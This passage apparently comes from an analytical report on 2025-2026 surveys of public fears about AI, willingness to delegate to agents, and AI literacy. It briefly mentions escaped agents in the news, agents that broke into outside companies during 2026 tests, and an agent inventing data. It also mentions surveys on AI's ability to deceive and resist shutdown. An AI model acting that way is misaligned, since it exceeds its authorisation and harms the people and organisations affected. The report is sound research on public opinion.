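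People who were more concerned about one danger also tended to be more concerned about the others. The average correlation between two concerns was 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and a single general level of concern accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Many of the people in Quinnipiac's 52% and 33% therefore probably share the same general unease about AI and gave different answers when they had to choose, so the two groups are unlikely to hold opposite views of it.

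Job loss ranked first in Anthropic's survey but fourth in Clearer Thinking's. This may be because Anthropic counted how many people worried at all, while Travis M. averaged how strongly they felt. A mild worry that most people share ranks higher by a count than by average strength. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which people could give high importance to both protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, and the two goals came out about even.

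### In people's own words

A list of possible fears can suggest ones that people didn't already have. The polling company Civiqs avoided this by asking, "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" and letting people type their own answers. *Public Perceptions of AI* (Civiqs, 2025) analyses 4,565 of these answers. Civiqs used AI to help sort each answer into one of 11 categories, according to the concern it expressed most strongly, and its staff reviewed the results. The last column below is an interpretation based on Civiqs's descriptions of the answers.

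| Main concern | Share of answers | Who or what would cause the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, mistakes and false output | 21% | Mostly the AI's errors, sometimes people who spread them |
| Malicious use | 14% | Criminals, governments, political groups |
| Lack of control and regulation | 12% | Companies and lawmakers |
| Dependence and loss of critical thinking | 11% | Users' own habits |
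| Job loss and economic effects | 9% | Employers |
| Deepfakes and identity fraud | 8% | Criminals and propagandists |
| AI becoming autonomous, "Terminator scenario" | 8% | The AI itself |
| Privacy | 7% | Companies that collect data |
| Bias | 7% | Programmers and training data |
| Environment | 2% | Companies that run data centres |
| Cheating in education | 1% | Students |

About 8% of the answers were mainly about AI acting on its own, compared with 22% for malicious use and deepfakes combined. One respondent thought the technology was benign and that "it is humans with bad intentions that are the problem". Many of those who feared AI itself referred to science fiction. "Terminator did not end well for the humans," one wrote, and another predicted that "we will serve it, or it will get rid of us".

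Respondents in the "lack of control" category complained that companies were rushing and that nobody was supervising them, which is a different fear from the one in the Terminator answers. One asked who was monitoring the experts who write the code. Poll questions about "human control" are therefore harder to interpret, because a person who wants AI under control may be thinking of a regulator rather than an off switch.

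The 8% could be too low, because someone who wrote mostly about scams and added a line about killer robots counted only under scams. It could also be too high, because Civiqs left out people who said AI was not unsafe or were unsure, so the share among all voters must be smaller. The question also made people less likely to mention job loss, since they don't usually call a product unsafe for threatening their jobs. That may be why jobs came only fifth.

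In April 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask 1,184 members of its American panel what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies. The interviewer then asked follow-up questions based on their replies, up to a total of 12. YouGov used AI to sort the conversations into 13 themes, and one person could count towards several. Everyday uses of AI came up most, in 63% of the interviews. Work and economic change came up in 29%, and long-term existential risk in 20%.

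That 20% covers much more than agents. YouGov's theme includes people turning AI into a weapon and shifts in who holds power, as well as AI escaping human control. YouGov's example reply compares AI's effect on society with those of the Industrial Revolution, nuclear power and the internet, and does not mention AI acting alone. YouGov put a more practical wish for control under privacy, where one man asked for a setting to choose when an AI should suggest something and when it should act.

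YouGov counted 1,383 mentions of existential risk, nearly six for each person who raised it, and it had the most negative tone of the 13 themes. Some of those mentions may have been replies to follow-up questions, though. YouGov also warns that the interviews don't represent the country. Everyone interviewed had agreed to chat with an AI, which people who are very afraid of it might well refuse to do.

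More people report a fear of AI acting alone when pollsters prompt them more. It was the main concern in 8% of the typed answers, part of a broad theme in 20% of the long interviews, and a worry for 27% of those who saw it on a list. A majority expressed it when CBS News asked directly. The surveys differ in other ways, and CBS News asked after the escaped agents had been in the news. Still, the pattern fits a fear that many people will acknowledge when asked but that isn't usually the first to come to mind.

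### Why misuse and jobs come first

People may put these dangers ahead of autonomous AI because they are nearer. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026), 58% of 1,741 voters said AI had already noticeably changed their lives. Criminals already use cloned voices to get money out of parents. Anthropic points out that the most common fears it recorded all have precedents in older technology, such as automation that cost people their jobs and social media that spread misinformation. One Civiqs respondent wrote that AI wasn't developed enough to be a problem yet but might become autonomous in 10 to 15 years. Someone with this view believes autonomous AI could be dangerous but has good reason to worry more about something else for now.

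But more people expect AI to cut jobs than worry about losing their own, so "nearer" can't just mean that people expect the harm to happen to them. Gallup found that 79% of people expected fewer American jobs within ten years. In the March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 7 in 10 people thought AI would cut jobs, but only 10% of employed people were very concerned that it would make their own jobs obsolete, and 20% were somewhat concerned. In the Clearer Thinking study, 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about the effects on their own lives.

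In Anthropic's survey, only about a fifth of the people who worried about cognitive dependency said they would feel significant disruption if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry about it. Many of the worried respondents were therefore presumably thinking of other people. Being able to easily picture a harm happening to someone seems to be enough to make people worry about it. This would also explain why terrorism, which very few Americans ever experience, worried more people than rogue AI did.

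The other explanation is that people don't know enough about loss of control to fear it. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in February what kind of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction and 2% virtual assistants. Agents were not among the answers given by 2% or more. People who think of AI as a chat window can imagine a scammer using it or a manager replacing staff with it, but a program that keeps working unattended is harder to imagine if they have never seen one.

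In an experiment by Travis M., about half of the participants saw a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the rest also read a longer description with examples. For superintelligence, the longer description included a version of the paperclip argument that used money instead of paperclips. Across all 16 concerns, the people who read the longer descriptions were only 0.14 points more concerned on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

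Travis M. took this as evidence that information has little effect on people's concern. That may be true of AI dangers in general, but the average barely reflects concern about loss of control. If the longer text had raised concern about superintelligence by a full point and changed nothing else, the average would have risen by only 0.06. Reading a few paragraphs is also a poor substitute for watching an agent work.

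The idea of a machine that turns on people is familiar, as the many references to *Terminator* show, but most people lack a realistic example. The films may even make the danger seem less real, because they put it in the same category as alien invasion.

Neither explanation accounts for how little Americans trust the people who make and use AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. After saying that AI itself wasn't frightening, one Civiqs respondent wrote, "Capitalists who want to replace workers with it do scare me." For someone who thinks this way, surveillance, propaganda and job loss are all harms that powerful people will cause with AI. Learning more about agents might not change how that person ranks the risks, because an agent that escapes is also the fault of the company that built it.

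Nearness explains the rankings better than unfamiliarity does, mainly because autonomous weapons and the gradual loss of control ranked so far above superintelligence. It is hard to be more certain, because the news about escaped agents made loss of control seem both nearer and more familiar. Both explanations therefore predict that fear of agents grew relative to fear of misuse in 2026. Quinnipiac's 33% came after that news, but there is no earlier figure to compare it with. Anthropic plans to repeat its survey regularly. If rogue AI ranks last again, that would be evidence against both explanations and suggest that distrust of people matters more.

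## Would people let an agent act for them?

In December 2025, 68% of Americans told YouGov that they would never trust AI to act on their behalf without reviewing each action, and in April 2026 more than half said they would not let an agent shop for them at all. Some may fear a runaway machine, but people also turn agents down because of money, privacy or lack of interest. The sparse data on actual use suggest that lack of interest matters a great deal.

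Willingness to delegate is still a useful second measure of fear. Respondents can say that AI might end humanity without committing to anything. But they could have to decide this week whether to give a program their credit card number, so their answer to that question should be closer to what they would really do.

### YouGov's polls on approval, shopping and oversight

The December figure comes from an online YouGov poll of 1,287 adults on 4 December. It asked what people would not trust AI to do, even in principle, and 63% also ruled out political decisions. Reviewing each action is a strict standard. AutoGPT required it by default in 2023, but few employers would check every step of a human assistant's work. Someone who only wanted the final say on important matters could easily be among the 68%.

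YouGov's questions about trust isolate the effect of autonomy better. On 4 December, 31% trusted AI at least somewhat to make recommendations or provide information, and 41% distrusted it. Four days later, YouGov asked another 1,187 Americans about AI systems that "go beyond providing information and make decisions and/or take actions". Only 18% trusted those systems, and 53% distrusted them. The 13-point drop is far too large to be due to chance, and the comparison is close to the experiment comparing chatbots with agents that was missing in 2023. But it measures trust, not fear, and some people may distrust agents only because they expect them to do the job badly.

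On 7 April 2026, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans to imagine using an agent to shop and to say how much they would be comfortable with it spending "without your final approval". Of these, 56% said they would not let AI shop for them at all, and 24% wanted to approve every transaction. Another 10% would allow more than $25 without approval. The remaining 10% or so presumably accepted a smaller sum or weren't sure.

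Companies with a commercial interest have asked similar questions and got very different results. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) describes a survey of 7,675 adults for Channel V Media, a public relations firm that helps brands appear in AI answers. *Study* (MediaPost, 2026) reports a survey by the marketing agency Croud. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) covers a survey of 2,026 adults by SEON, which sells fraud detection. The payments company Visa also worked with YouGov on a poll of 1,000 Americans.

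| Survey | Question, in short | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2026 | How much could an agent spend without your approval? | 10% more than $25 | YouGov |
| Channel V Media, June 2026 | Which everyday tasks would you let an agent take on? | 40% at least one, 11% buying groceries | Rijo |
| YouGov with Visa | How likely are you to let AI make purchases for you? | 42% very or somewhat likely | YouGov |
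| SEON, published November 2026 | Are you comfortable with an agent using your card for a purchase you requested? | 50% uncomfortable | Bacudo |
| Croud, published August 2026 | Are you open to AI purchasing on your behalf? | 69% open | MediaPost |

The higher figures mostly come from questions that leave out the conditions under which an agent would act. In the Visa poll, 81% of the likely users would not be comfortable with an agent spending more than $100 without authorisation. The other 19% amount to about 8% of all respondents. Channel V Media's 40% counts anyone who picked at least one task from a list, so a longer list would have produced a higher number. Booking a restaurant was the most popular task, at 12%.

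Hale (2026), in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent*, reported an Accenture survey in which 74% trusted a personal agent more than their best friend, but only one in ten consumers trusted agents to complete transactions without their approval. The second figure matches YouGov's 10% and is much easier to believe.

Between 26 and 29 June 2026, YouGov asked 1,126 adult citizens from its opt-in panel what they would let AI do without any human review or oversight. Sixty-five percent said they definitely would not let it fly a plane they were on. More than half also said they definitely would not let it drive on a highway with their family on board (57%), select and attack military targets (57%), act as their lawyer (55%) or make hiring decisions about them (55%). A Rutgers survey found that fewer than one in ten would let AI make high-stakes decisions unsupervised.

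People were most willing to let AI negotiate the price of a major purchase or answer their calls and messages (28% each), followed by letting it decide on their own mortgage or loan applications (25%). The loan question doesn't measure delegation as the other two do, because the bank chooses whether to use AI, not the customer. The 28% who would accept an AI negotiator is compatible with the 10% who would let an agent spend over $25, since people can let AI negotiate and then pay the seller themselves.

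Willingness to let an agent act varied more with experience of AI than with anything else YouGov reported. Among people who used AI tools at least daily, 52% would definitely or probably let AI negotiate a major purchase unsupervised, compared with 8% of those who never used them. In April, 34% of people who had used AI to find recipes ruled out agentic shopping altogether, compared with 56% of the public as a whole. Webster (2026) found the same pattern in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?*, using data on who is ready to hand over control first.

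Using AI probably increases trust in it somewhat, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to start using it, and a poll taken at one moment can't separate the two effects. Recipe users may just like trying new things.

### What the Global Dialogues found

There is less evidence from outside the United States. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* describes the sixth round of its Global Dialogues, held in 2025 and devoted to agents. About 1,000 people from around 70 countries took part in online sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, matched each region's share of the sample to its share of the world's population. Where participants were hard to find, it accepted people from any country in the region, first come, first served, so a regional result may depend heavily on one or two countries.

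The project asked how AI should behave when it handles money, suggests medical actions or organises family logistics. About eight in ten participants preferred a system that asks permission before acting, even if this made it slower. This question is better than most because it made people weigh the safeguard against the delay. Among those who used AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it made a mistake. Three quarters of participants thought automatic refunds for AI's financial errors were very important, though hardly anyone had delegated their finances to AI.

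These participants used AI unusually often. Among those aged 18 to 35, 53% used it daily, as did 42% of older adults, compared with 18% of Americans in an April 2026 YouGov poll. In YouGov's polls, frequent users were much more willing to do without oversight, so a more typical sample of the world's population might have wanted agents to ask permission even more often. But the questions differ too much to be sure.

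In November 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab tested whether people change their minds about agents after learning about and discussing them. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India received balanced briefing materials, questioned experts and talked in small groups. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but became more open to those if the agent had to get approval before finalising an action. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*.

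Meta, PayPal and other companies that stand to gain from agents collaborated on the forum, and the finding that people will accept agents with the right safeguards suits their interests. But outside organisations vetted the briefing materials for balance, and the preference for approval fits YouGov's results. It is also, to some extent, a preference for less autonomy, since an agent that waits for approval at important steps acts alone only on the rest.

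### What a refusal can mean

Someone who refuses to let an agent buy groceries might fear that it will escape human control, distrust the company behind it, worry about their bank details, or simply enjoy shopping. A poll that records only the refusal does not distinguish between these reasons.

The most direct evidence is about money and privacy. In SEON's survey, 20% named a scammer getting into the agent or their accounts as a main concern, and another 20% named the agent sharing personal or financial information without permission. The survey also found that 43% weren't confident they could tell whether an agent's request for information was legitimate. SEON published these results after the news about escaped agents, yet the leading worries were still about fraud and data. This matches the wider ranking of fears, in which misuse comes ahead of AI acting alone. But SEON is a fraud-prevention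 company, so its questions focused on fraud.

Distrust of companies is common too. Across 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* found that 55% of participants trusted AI chatbots but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them. Someone who trusts a chatbot but not its maker may be happy to ask it for advice and still refuse to give the company access to a bank account. In SEON's survey, 65% of those with an opinion said that the company behind an agent should take responsibility if the agent completes a fraudulent transaction. Refunds and liability rules would reassure people who distrust the companies, but not those who fear losing control of AI altogether.

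Fear of a runaway system is the hardest motive to identify in these answers. In YouGov's poll of 4 December, 77% were concerned that AI could threaten humanity, including 39% who were very concerned. Many of the people who wanted to review each action must also have had this worry, but it wasn't necessarily their reason for wanting review. People refused more firmly when a mistake could lead to a death or a lost job, and ordinary fear of mistakes explains this without any fear that the AI would rebel.

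Age differences also suggest that refusing to let an agent act is not mainly a sign of general worry about AI. In SEON's survey, 65% of baby boomers were uncomfortable with an agent using their card, compared with 34% of millennials. Yet by mid-2026, adults under 30 were more worried about AI in general than people aged 50 to 64.

Some people don't want the service. Only 12% of Channel V Media's respondents would let an agent book a restaurant table, a nearly harmless task that most people can do themselves in a minute. In the same survey, 18% called agents a good idea and 41% were unsure, which looks more like indifference than alarm.

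### Do people use agents anyway?

Few people seem to let agents act for them, although surveys don't measure this reliably. Channel V Media found that 8% of American adults used agents, while SEON found that 68% used one at least once a week. SEON's figure can't be right if "agent" means software that acts by itself, because only 49% of adults had ever used a chatbot when Pew Research Center asked in February (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*). Many of SEON's respondents were probably thinking of chatbots, voice assistants or other familiar software.

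In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which could carry out tasks such as buying the ingredients for a dinner party. The Information reported that four million paying customers, about 11% of the total, used it each week at its peak, but that the number fell below one million within a few months. A person with knowledge of the project said that people didn't quite know what to do with it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that some didn't know it existed, and that it had problems with speed, reliability and security.

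The four million were willing to try an agent, so fear of agents in general can't easily explain why most of them stopped. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, notes that the agent asked for approval before sensitive steps, so it already had the safeguard that people tell pollsters they want. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), researchers watched 31 people try commercial agents for the first time. The participants, most of them frequent chatbot users, were impressed but struggled to use the agents well.

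In a similar case, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout in September 2025 to let people buy products inside ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2025), users pressed "Buy" and confirmed the order, delivery and payment details, so no purchase went through without approval. Six months later, OpenAI and the retailers had moved on to other approaches after what Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) called "lackluster results". Shoppers browsed in ChatGPT but finished their orders elsewhere, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI’s big ChatGPT Instant Checkout plan just changed*. The polls correctly suggested that people would be slow to buy through AI, but people who objected only to AI spending money without approval had no reason to avoid this feature.

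Use of agents grew quickly once the products improved. *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that OpenAI's coding agent Codex and its office agent ChatGPT Work together passed 10 million weekly users in July 2026. Use had risen about 2.5 times in the week after OpenAI released GPT-5.6. Public attitudes don't change that fast, so the better model, the launch of ChatGPT Work and OpenAI's looser usage limits are more likely causes. ChatGPT had nearly a billion weekly users at the time, according to Palazzolo and Woo's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target*, so the agents had only about 1% as many. The 10 million figure leaves out other companies' agents.

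The tasks people give agents fit the polls better than the number of people using them does. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) studied the agent in Comet, a web browser made by Perplexity, where most of the researchers worked. Between July and October 2025, 55% of requests were for personal use. Shopping made up 10%, and the most common tasks were help with course exercises, summarising research, editing documents and searching for products. Making a purchase was not among the top five. Comet's agent carries on without approval once started, but people mostly used it for tasks where a mistake would do them little harm.

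The people who tried the Comet browser's agent were far from typical. The largest group, 28%, worked in digital technology. People who got the browser on its first day made, on average, nine times as many requests to the agent as those who joined when it opened to everyone. An agent's total use can therefore be high even when most of the public rarely uses it.

People may also insist less on approving an agent's actions once they use it regularly. The Decoder reported that in Anthropic's study of its programming agent, Claude Code, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often. Some of this difference is selection, because people whose agent worked badly presumably stopped using it. But approving hundreds of harmless steps is tedious, and people who sincerely tell a pollster they would review each action may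 not do so for long.

Stated reluctance therefore predicts roughly how many people use agents and which tasks they avoid, but not which products succeed or how closely people supervise their agents. Researchers could test this better by asking people whether they would delegate a task, then giving them a working agent and recording what they do with it over several months. Nobody seems to have done this with a sample of the general public.

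## How much do non-specialists know about AI and agents?

Almost every adult in the United States and Britain has heard of AI, and 59% of Americans said in a Rutgers University survey in the summer of 2026 that they understood the basics of how it works. When Rutgers tested the same people on 12 statements about AI, they judged 48% correctly on average, about what they would have scored by guessing. In an earlier survey, 45% of respondents thought that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. Almost no research has measured whether people understand how an AI agent could do harm.

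A person can have one kind of knowledge about AI without the others. Someone might follow AI news closely, feel well informed, and pass a quiz about chatbots, yet not understand why a program told to free up space on a computer might delete the only copy of the family photographs.

### Having heard of AI

In February 2026, 96% of American adults had heard or read at least a little about AI, and 48% had heard or read a lot, according to a Pew survey of 5,119 people reported in *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The share who had heard a lot was 26% in December 2022 and rose by 7 points in each of the next three surveys, to 47% in June 2025. It rose only one more point by February 2026, but the last two figures aren't strictly comparable because Pew had dropped a sentence describing AI from the question.

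British figures are similar. The UK government's *AI skills for life and work* found that 97% had heard of AI. Verian's *nearly seven in ten Britons use AI for at least one purpose* (2026), which used a randomly recruited panel, found that 90% had heard of AI tools such as ChatGPT.

Awareness of AI varies widely by age and education. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports that in June 2025, 62% of adults under 30 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over. The share was 60% among people with postgraduate degrees and 38% among those who had not gone beyond high school.

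How much people say they have heard about AI is also an unreliable measure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,240 Americans this question twice in 2026, about four months apart. The correlation between their two answers was 0.56, so the first accounted for only about a third of the variation in the second. Their views on whether AI would be good for the country were more stable (0.64). In the full samples, the share who said they had heard "a great deal" fell from 27% to 23%, though nobody could have heard less in total by July than by March. People are probably reporting a rough impression of how much AI has been in the news lately.

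In Pew's February survey, 29% of people said chatbots were the first type of AI that came to mind. Fewer than 0.5% of answers fell into the category "AI agents and agentic AI", according to the full results in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026).

This result doesn't show how many Americans have heard of agents, since driverless cars also got less than 0.5% and nearly everybody must have heard of those. But it does suggest that when a pollster asks whether "AI" is developing too fast or does more harm than good, hardly anyone is likely to think first of an agent. In most polls about AI, many people are giving their views on chatbots.

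### Saying that one understands it

The share of Americans who say they understand the basics of AI rose from 50% in late 2024 to 59% in summer 2026, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Quinnipiac University polls asked about a higher level of knowledge and found no such rise. The share who said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI was 47% in April 2025 and 45% in March 2026, when 19% said they knew hardly anything.

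In the British government's survey, four out of five people said they could explain AI at least in part (17% in detail and 63% partially), and another 17% had heard of it but could not explain it. A partial explanation is a broad category, though. It would cover both a software engineer who doesn't claim to understand all the mathematics and someone who can only say that AI means clever computers.

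Confidence in using a chatbot is weak evidence that someone understands how it works. Pew found that among the 49% of Americans who use chatbots, 37% were extremely or very confident in their ability to do so, and another 46% were somewhat confident. Among those who don't use them, 55% gave not knowing how as at least a minor reason, or about 28% of all adults. Lack of interest was a more common reason, at 83%.

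### What the test scores mean

Rutgers surveyed 5,154 American adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026 for the National AI Opinion Monitor. The participants were online volunteers, and the researchers weighted their responses by age, education, internet use and other traits. Each person judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The 27% who used AI every day were far more confident than everyone else. These daily users judged 49% of the statements correctly, and 82% of them said they understood the basics of AI.

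Daily users, who were 27% of the sample, averaged 49%, and the whole sample averaged 48%, so the other 73% must have averaged about 48% too. By the same calculation, only about half of them claimed to understand the basics. Daily users were about 30 percentage points more likely to say they understood AI, but scored perhaps one point higher.

A score of 48% is no better than guessing if people could answer only true or false, because guessing gets 50% on average. Rutgers did not list the 12 statements in its announcement or say whether "not sure" was an option. It was an option in the project's first quiz, in late 2024, which is described in Rutgers University's *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S*. That quiz had eight statements, three true and five false, and the researchers sorted people into three groups by the number they got right.

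If a person answers each of the eight statements correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of exactly *k* correct answers is C(8, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)⁸⁻ᵏ, where C(8, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* statements out of eight. Guessing between "accurate" and "inaccurate" with a coin toss gives *p* = 1/2. Picking at random among all three answers gives *p* = 1/3, because "not sure" never counts as correct.

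| Correct out of 8 | Rutgers's label | Respondents in 2024 | Tossing a coin | Picking among three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Low knowledge | 27% | 14% | 47% |
| 3–4 | Medium knowledge | 51% | 49% | 44% |
| 5–8 | High knowledge | 23% | 36% | 9% |

The public scored lower than they would have by guessing "accurate" or "inaccurate" at random, but higher than by picking at random among all three answers. This is probably because many people chose "not sure", which earned nothing, when a guess would have earned half a mark on average. The knowledge labels are also rather odd. Someone who distrusted anything said about AI and called all eight statements inaccurate would have got five right and counted as highly knowledgeable.

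If the 2026 test worked the same way, 48% is less bad than it looks. People who were unsure about a quarter of the statements and right about 64% of the rest would score 48%. If the test offered only two answers, the public did no better than chance. Even that wouldn't show that people know nothing, because researchers like to include popular misconceptions in such tests, and a population can score below 50% on those while knowing plenty of other things. The gap between 59% and 48% doesn't measure overconfidence either, since 59% is a percentage of people and 48% is a percentage of statements.

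The comparison between daily users and everyone else is much more reliable, because both groups judged the same statements, whatever their difficulty. The result is even more striking if "not sure" was an option. Confident people should choose it less often and guess more, and about half of their guesses would be right, so daily users should have scored noticeably higher even without knowing more. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concluded that use seems to raise confidence considerably faster than knowledge. It is harder to establish that use raises confidence than that it adds little knowledge, because people who are already comfortable with technology are also more likely to take up AI.

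Tests of this kind also go out of date. *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101*, an older article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a quiz on which 79% of Americans "incorrectly believed" that AI could write basic software by itself. Agents now do this routinely. The 64% who thought AI could transcribe a conversation as well as an adult also got no credit. Anyone who learned the quiz's answers and never revised them would now badly underestimate what an agent can do. Questions about how AI works stay valid longer than questions about what it can't do yet.

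### How people think a chatbot works

The best survey questions about how AI works come from the think tank Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research, which questioned 2,301 American adults in August 2025 and published the full data. Mishra (2026), an education researcher, examined the answers that their report had not covered in *How do people think AI works?* He wanted to know how far public understanding lagged behind conversations among people in the field.

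When asked what chatbots do, 86% of respondents chose writing and answering questions with text. Far fewer (39%) correctly answered that a chatbot becomes able to write by reading huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written down rules for writing and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

The next question was what the AI is doing when it responds to somebody:

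| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human in the background writes | 6% |

Most people were not guessing, even though the 28% who answered correctly is barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Guesses would have spread evenly over the four answers, and the actual answers did not. If everyone who picked the hidden human was guessing, and equal numbers of guessers picked each of the other answers, guessers made up at most 24% of the sample. That leaves about 22% who knew the right answer and at least 39% who really did picture a database, so a large part of the public has a definite but mistaken idea of how a chatbot works.

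A chatbot composes its answer after the question arrives, rather than retrieving a complete answer stored somewhere. The belief that it retrieves one is understandable, because many chatbots can now search the web and show links to the pages they found, which looks a lot like looking up an answer.

Regular users did no better, with 27% correct and 44% choosing the database, which agrees with the Rutgers result. A simple explanation is that a chat window looks the same whether the text comes from a database, a script or a model predicting one word after another, so using it more gives people no reason to change their minds. However, frequent users and college graduates were more often right about how AI had learned to write.

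Searchlight also asked what it means when an AI "hallucinates", the usual term for making things up. About half (51%) knew, while 21% thought it meant the AI was creating images in its mind and 18% that it was overwhelmed by too many questions. The question tests vocabulary, so Mishra goes too far in reading the result as half the public not knowing that AI can make things up. Plenty of people who don't know the term do know that chatbots get things wrong. Among Americans who don't use chatbots, 75% told Pew that not trusting them to give accurate information was at least a minor reason.

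### Why the wrong picture matters for agents

If a chatbot looks up its answers, or follows a script or rules that programmers wrote, it can hardly do anything that nobody planned. On the first view, a wrong answer means that somebody put in a wrong entry, which somebody can correct. On the second, a harmful action is one that a programmer wrote, by mistake or out of malice.

The model produces each of an agent's steps from the text it has so far, rather than taking them from a list of that kind. If the database existed, LangChain's weather agent would have had to find its made-up temperatures there. Likewise, no programmer wrote the plan that agents used to break into outside companies during tests in 2026. The models put it together from small steps while working on the task they had been given.

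People who think AI follows a script can still be afraid of it, but logically they should fear whoever wrote the script. This might be one reason Americans rank misuse and distrust of companies above autonomous AI among their worries. That is only a guess, and checking it would require asking the same people how a chatbot works and which danger worries them more.

The mistaken belief that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database shouldn't be given too much weight, for two reasons. First, the correct answer can mislead too, because a program that merely guesses the next word sounds harmless. Someone who knows that much, but doesn't know that other software can carry out the words as commands, may find a dangerous agent even harder to imagine than someone who believes in the database. Second, people often foresee unplanned behaviour without knowing the mechanism behind it. Dog owners can't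 explain a dog's brain, but they know from experience that a dog may bite, and anyone who has given a new colleague vague instructions knows that the colleague may misinterpret them. Most of the public lacks that kind of experience with agents.

### Do people know what an AI agent is?

No large survey appears to have asked the general public what an AI agent is. Market researchers sometimes ask whether people are familiar with agents for a particular purpose, such as shopping, but the answers are hard to trust. Many of the people who told the fraud-detection company SEON that they used an agent every week probably took the word to mean any AI they can talk to.

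In April 2026, YouGov asked an American woman aged 55 or over what she would say to the heads of AI companies. She said they should protect children "who consult with your AI agents" and not give deceptive or inaccurate responses. She apparently meant chatbots, since she described something that children consult and that gives responses. She is only one person, but the confusion is natural because "agent" was already the usual word for a person who sells houses or answers the phone at a bank. Companies add to the confusion by using the term for very simple products.

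Most consumers have little experience with AI agents, according to *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), which the British competition regulator published in March. They have mostly used AI as a tool that helps with a decision and leaves the coordinating, checking and acting to them. The agents they do encounter usually have a narrow role, such as a customer service system that processes a refund or a shopping assistant that asks for confirmation before it orders. Some people must have dealt with an agent without realising it. The paper gives no figures on how many consumers know the term.

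The autonomous machine Americans are most likely to have at home may be a robot vacuum. Pew found that 13% of adults own one that uses AI to work out a room's layout and clean on its own. Owning one teaches people little about software agents, because a vacuum can only move around and clean floors, while an agent with a command line can do nearly anything a person could do at the same computer.

### Can people explain how an agent goes wrong?

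The British regulator lists several dangers of AI agents that don't involve extinction and that a shopper could easily understand. An agent might steer its owner towards products that make more money for somebody else. It might invent a fact, as chatbots do, and then make a payment or change a contract because of it. People who have delegated a job for a long time may get worse at noticing when the agent does it badly. None of these dangers requires a machine with ambitions of its own, so a person could understand them all without having heard the argument that capable agents will seek power. Someone who knows that story from *Terminator* could still be unaware of them.

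Surveys have come close to testing this kind of knowledge. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 22% of Americans thought generative AI could make the right decisions without human supervision, and 20% thought it could tell right from wrong. The university takes this to mean that Americans see AI as having limited agency, which is one possible reading. But someone who doubts that AI makes the right decisions unsupervised may think that it can't do anything by itself, or that it can but will get it wrong. The second view is close to a correct account of why agents are risky, and the question doesn't separate the two. The Future of Life Institute (2025) came closer by testing what people knew about AI's abilities. It found that just under half of adults could accurately judge AI's ability to deceive, and fewer could accurately judge its ability to resist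 being shut down. However, people can know that a system can do this without knowing why it would.

Interviews should be better at bringing out people's reasons, but the large ones have been too general. YouGov also interviewed more than 1,200 adults in Britain, who had agreed to chat with its AI interviewer and were not a representative sample. The opening question was again what they would say to the leaders of AI companies, so someone who understood agents well would have had to raise the subject unprompted. In Civiqs's survey, many of those who feared AI acting on its own cited a film, which shows where they got the idea but gives little evidence of whether they could have explained it.

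A researcher could easily test whether non-specialists understand the risks of agents by describing one with an ordinary job, such as clearing space on a full computer, and asking people what might go wrong and why. "Hackers could get in" is a sensible answer about misuse, and "It might make a mistake" is true of any software. "It might delete my photos, because that frees up the most space" shows that the person understands how an agent can do harm while following its instructions. Nobody knows how many people would give the last answer. It might be more than the quiz scores suggest, because YouGov's respondents trusted AI much less when the question described it as taking actions, and they didn't need to know the word "agent" to answer.

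## Does knowing more about AI make people more worried?

The answer depends on the kind of knowledge. In a 2025 survey, Americans who knew more about what AI could already do were much more likely to accept its dangers as reasons not to build superhuman systems. But Americans who use AI heavily are less negative about it than those who never use it, and people who build AI are less negative than the public. These are correlations, so knowledge might cause worry, but worried people might also read more about AI or avoid using it. In experiments, headlines about extinction slightly raised people's ratings of the danger. The audience at a Harvard talk also became more worried, but that study had no control group.

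### Knowing what AI can do

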